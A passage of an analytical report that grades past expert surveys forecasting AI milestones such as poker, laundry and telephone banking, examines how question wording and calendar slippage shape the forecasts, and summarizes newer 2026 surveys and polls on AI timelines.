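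The panel forecast what laboratories could do, but these grades record only what they have publicly done. The analyst guessed that if leading laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of meeting two of four neglected milestones: Angry Birds, laundry, Go on a human's number of games, and Atari after 20 minutes of practice. This would have barely changed the score, because three of the four had 50% forecasts.

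### The 2022 panel did much worse

Alexander also graded the summer 2022 survey, a year after it took place. He had found no general bias in the 2016 survey, with six milestones arriving before the panel's 50% year and six after it. For the 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and none on time or late. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by then.

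The poker forecasts are the oddest. The 2016 panel's median date was 2019, the year Pluribus won. The 2022 panel answered the same question three years after that win and said 2027. It also gave 2025 for writing simple Python programs and for grouping unfamiliar objects, though Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

The 2022 panel was also poor at guessing the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the tasks it expected AI to master soonest and those AI did master at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With only 32 tasks, the true correlation could easily be zero or somewhat higher than his estimate. His grades also cover only the first year after the survey, which is too soon to test most of its forecasts.

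### The grades in late 2026

By late 2026, the 2016 panel's 50% year had passed for every milestone in the table. The dates are medians, so some differ by a year or two from the averaged forecasts that Grace and colleagues published.

| Milestone | 50% year, 2016 panel | 50% year, 2022 panel | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Probably feasible since 2019, though no program has entered |
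| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not shown |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 2025 | Not shown, probably feasible |
| Folding laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Not shown |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not shown for the whole job |
| School history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached |
| Go on a human's number of games | 2024 | 2032 | Not shown |
| Explaining moves in games | 2026 | 2031 | Probably reached |
| Five-kilometre race on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Probably reached, if the reported race time is right |

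The 2016 panel's forecasts look less accurate now than they did in 2023. For nine of the 32 milestones, the date by which the panel gave AI a 90% chance of success had passed by mid-2026. If the panel were well calibrated, AI should have reached about eight of the nine. It had reached four by 2023: poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions. There is still no public demonstration of AI reaching the milestones for StarCraft, telephone banking, Angry Birds and laundry. The ninth, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, was still unmet when graders checked in 2023.

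Counting StarCraft and Angry Birds as feasible would bring the total to six, still short of eight. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for telephone banking and laundry, because companies have had strong commercial reasons to try both.

The 2016 panel's forecasts looked so accurate on average because its errors went in both directions. AI progressed more slowly than the panel expected at games and robotics, and faster at writing text and code. Among the milestones that involve people, the panel was too early on telephone banking, about right on poker, and probably too late on explaining moves, which it put in 2026, although the evidence for that one is thin.

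### Does the wording decide the answer?

Respondents in 2023 put machines that outdo people at every task 17 years away when asked for the year a given probability would be reached, and 34 years away when asked for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski shows that the question format also had a large effect on forecasts for retail sales. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, while only about 15% of those asked for years put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

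Nobody knows why the two formats produce different forecasts. Respondents who supply probabilities are shown three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and some may take these as a hint about what range is sensible. The effect is less regular for single tasks than for whole occupations. In a sample of ten milestones from 2016, supplying probabilities gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. For a hit song, respondents who supplied years put the chance at 50% in ten years, while those who supplied probabilities put it at 27.5% by the same date.

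The record doesn't clearly favour either format. The people who supplied years were closer on poker, but they also gave 90% to those nine milestones, where more caution would have helped them. The people who supplied probabilities in 2016 gave them for ten years ahead at the earliest, which was mid-2026. Their forecasts for that date can now be scored too, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

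The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after several about particular jobs, including surgery, which may have led people to picture the hardest cases.

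Adamczewski combines both questions into one forecast, which puts the 50% year at 2073, and reports a range instead of a single year. In his analysis, the experts give a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range summarizes the respondents' beliefs better, but when the same population gives two incompatible answers, a date halfway between them isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

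Wording can mislead readers as well as respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. After critics objected, the institute restated it as a forecast of what panelists will say, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

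An expert's answer to the institute's question can be far from her own probability of rapid progress. If she is sure that AI will progress at a moderate pace, but also that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, her answer is 23% and her probability of rapid progress is zero.

### Do the dates recede with the calendar?

Alexander describes Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, under which human-level AI is always predicted to be about 30 years away. He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, so the predicted date gets later whenever someone repeats the question.

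Alexander found that forecasters' dates moved a median of three years later between 2016 and 2022. The dates would have moved six years later if forecasters had only kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and would not have moved if they had never done this and had learned nothing new.

The round numbers support his suspicion. In 2016, the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them, so poker, laundry, telephone banking and the Putnam mathematics competition were all forecast for 2027. With half the milestones sharing a date, the forecasts give little information about their order, which probably explains part of the weak correlation.

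Some slippage is correct, however. The 2016 respondents gave telephone banking a 50% chance by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2026. Suppose one of them reached the summer of 2022 and saw that AI still couldn't do it. She has to drop the 50 points of probability that lay before that date. Of the 50 that remain, 40 lie between 2022 and 2026. If they are spread evenly, she reaches 25, half of the remainder, after about two and a half years. Her new 50% year is therefore the end of 2024, even if she has learned nothing else. The 2022 panel said 2027, so this adjustment accounts for about half of the five-year slip.

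This also explains which dates moved. All 13 milestones that the 2016 panel had put less than ten years away moved later, by two to eight years. Many that it had put exactly ten years away moved only one year later, because the median forecast fell from ten years away to five. The research and writing milestones moved much earlier, by 29 years for publishable mathematics, 24 for the Putnam competition and 14 for a bestselling novel.

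The reply doesn't help with poker. The eight-year slip there happened after a program had already beaten the professionals.

The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task has not moved later. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts noted that the date had hardly changed in six years, so the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37. Since then, the forecast date has become much earlier.

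| Survey | All tasks, 50% year | Years away | All occupations, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

### Did the panels know what AI could already do?

The simplest explanation for the 2022 panel's poker date is that most respondents hadn't followed poker research. They were published machine-learning researchers who might have spent years working on image recognition or robot arms.

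Alexander considers the defence that these were trick questions. A researcher who sees a milestone on a survey about the future may assume that nobody has reached it yet, and conclude that she misunderstood the description. Respondents could answer "zero years", and a few did, but most people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about the past.

He tests this defence with five milestones that were still open when the survey closed. ChatGPT met all five about three months later, according to his judges. The questions were ordinary, and a well-informed respondent could have known that such systems were close. The panel's median forecasts for the five were four, five, five, nine and ten years, with the nine-year forecast being for explaining moves in games.

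This is strong evidence against the trick-question defence, but it depends on the ruling that ChatGPT met all five milestones. Strict graders dispute at least the sorting milestone and could reasonably dispute the one about explaining moves. Still, a panel that was only unlucky would have predicted some milestones too late and others too early, and this one predicted all nine too late.

The poker date is easier to defend than the others, because a respondent could have known about Pluribus and still doubted that it could win a tournament. That doubt is probably wrong under the survey's definition of feasible.

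### Do professional forecasters do better?

AI researchers aren't trained to forecast, so Alexander also looked at Metaculus, a site where people make thousands of predictions and those with good records get more weight. One user, Vasco Grilo, had scored Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, and compared them with Laplace's rule of succession. This rule estimates a probability from past frequency alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* chances, the rule gives (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

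Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The margin on AI questions was therefore 70% as large, though Alexander says it was only about half. Either skilled forecasters did worse on AI than on other subjects, or the site asked harder questions about it.

The forecasters were much less steady on the broadest question. The site's date for a fairly modest form of general AI started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason and fell sharply in the spring of 2022. Some forecasters attributed that last drop to a Google paper, but the paper mostly confirmed what GPT-3 had suggested. Regular scoring rewards accurate forecasts about the near future, but it may do little to improve forecasts on questions that won't be settled for decades.

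Alexander still thinks the forecasts are worth having, because a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is better than nothing and people who throw out a weak forecast usually replace it with a guess that suits them. This is a fair defence of using the panels to judge whether a milestone is five or fifty years away, but not of using them to predict whether AI will be able to do telephone banking before laundry.

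### What the newest surveys say

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the result in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that the 50% year is 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, so the answers to the two questions still differ by 56 years.

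The organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and used 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. The 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15%, so the new sample may lean further towards people with strong views.

Researchers disagree about which way the survey samples are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think they probably have too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. People at those companies tend to expect faster progress than academics do, so the two biases would partly cancel out, though nobody has measured either.

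The answers were also about 20 months old at publication. Respondents in December 2024 had not seen AI beat champion debaters in text chats, and most of the evidence on AI in customer service, medicine and job interviews came later. If the trend between surveys continued, the same people would probably give earlier dates now.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has more recent forecasts, but they are about software. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 on when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert saw a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

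All three groups expected that by the end of 2026, the longest such task AI could handle would take between three and three and a half hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. METR, which measures this, added a stronger model to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many of the answers probably don't reflect it.

The same panel forecasts when general AI will arrive, defined as AI that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Those occupations would include therapist, negotiator and telephone operator. Assuming general AI arrives this century, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

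A poll by the news outlet Cybernews gave very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 AI researchers answered it in early October 2026. Of these, 22% said that general AI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll used a much looser definition, which required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

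Some of those answers are inconsistent. Only 19% said that current methods are enough to reach general AI, although 22% said that it already exists. At least a few of the people in the second group must therefore have said that current methods only might be enough, as 26% did, or given an even less consistent answer. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that researchers in 2026 still answer such questions without much of a mental model behind their answers, as Alexander suspected of the earlier panels.

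Few current forecasts directly cover tasks that involve people, so forecasts for those tasks mostly have to be inferred from general ones. Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2042. That implies at least a 50% chance for each particular task, including teaching, negotiation and therapy, leaving aside whatever depends on being human. Few of the researchers would accept that conclusion while also dating the automation of the last occupation to 2098.

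The more specific forecasts are for nearer dates: 2027 for telephone banking (2022 survey), about 2030 for a robot winning a live poker competition (Metaculus), and the first half of the 2030s for retail sales (2023 survey).
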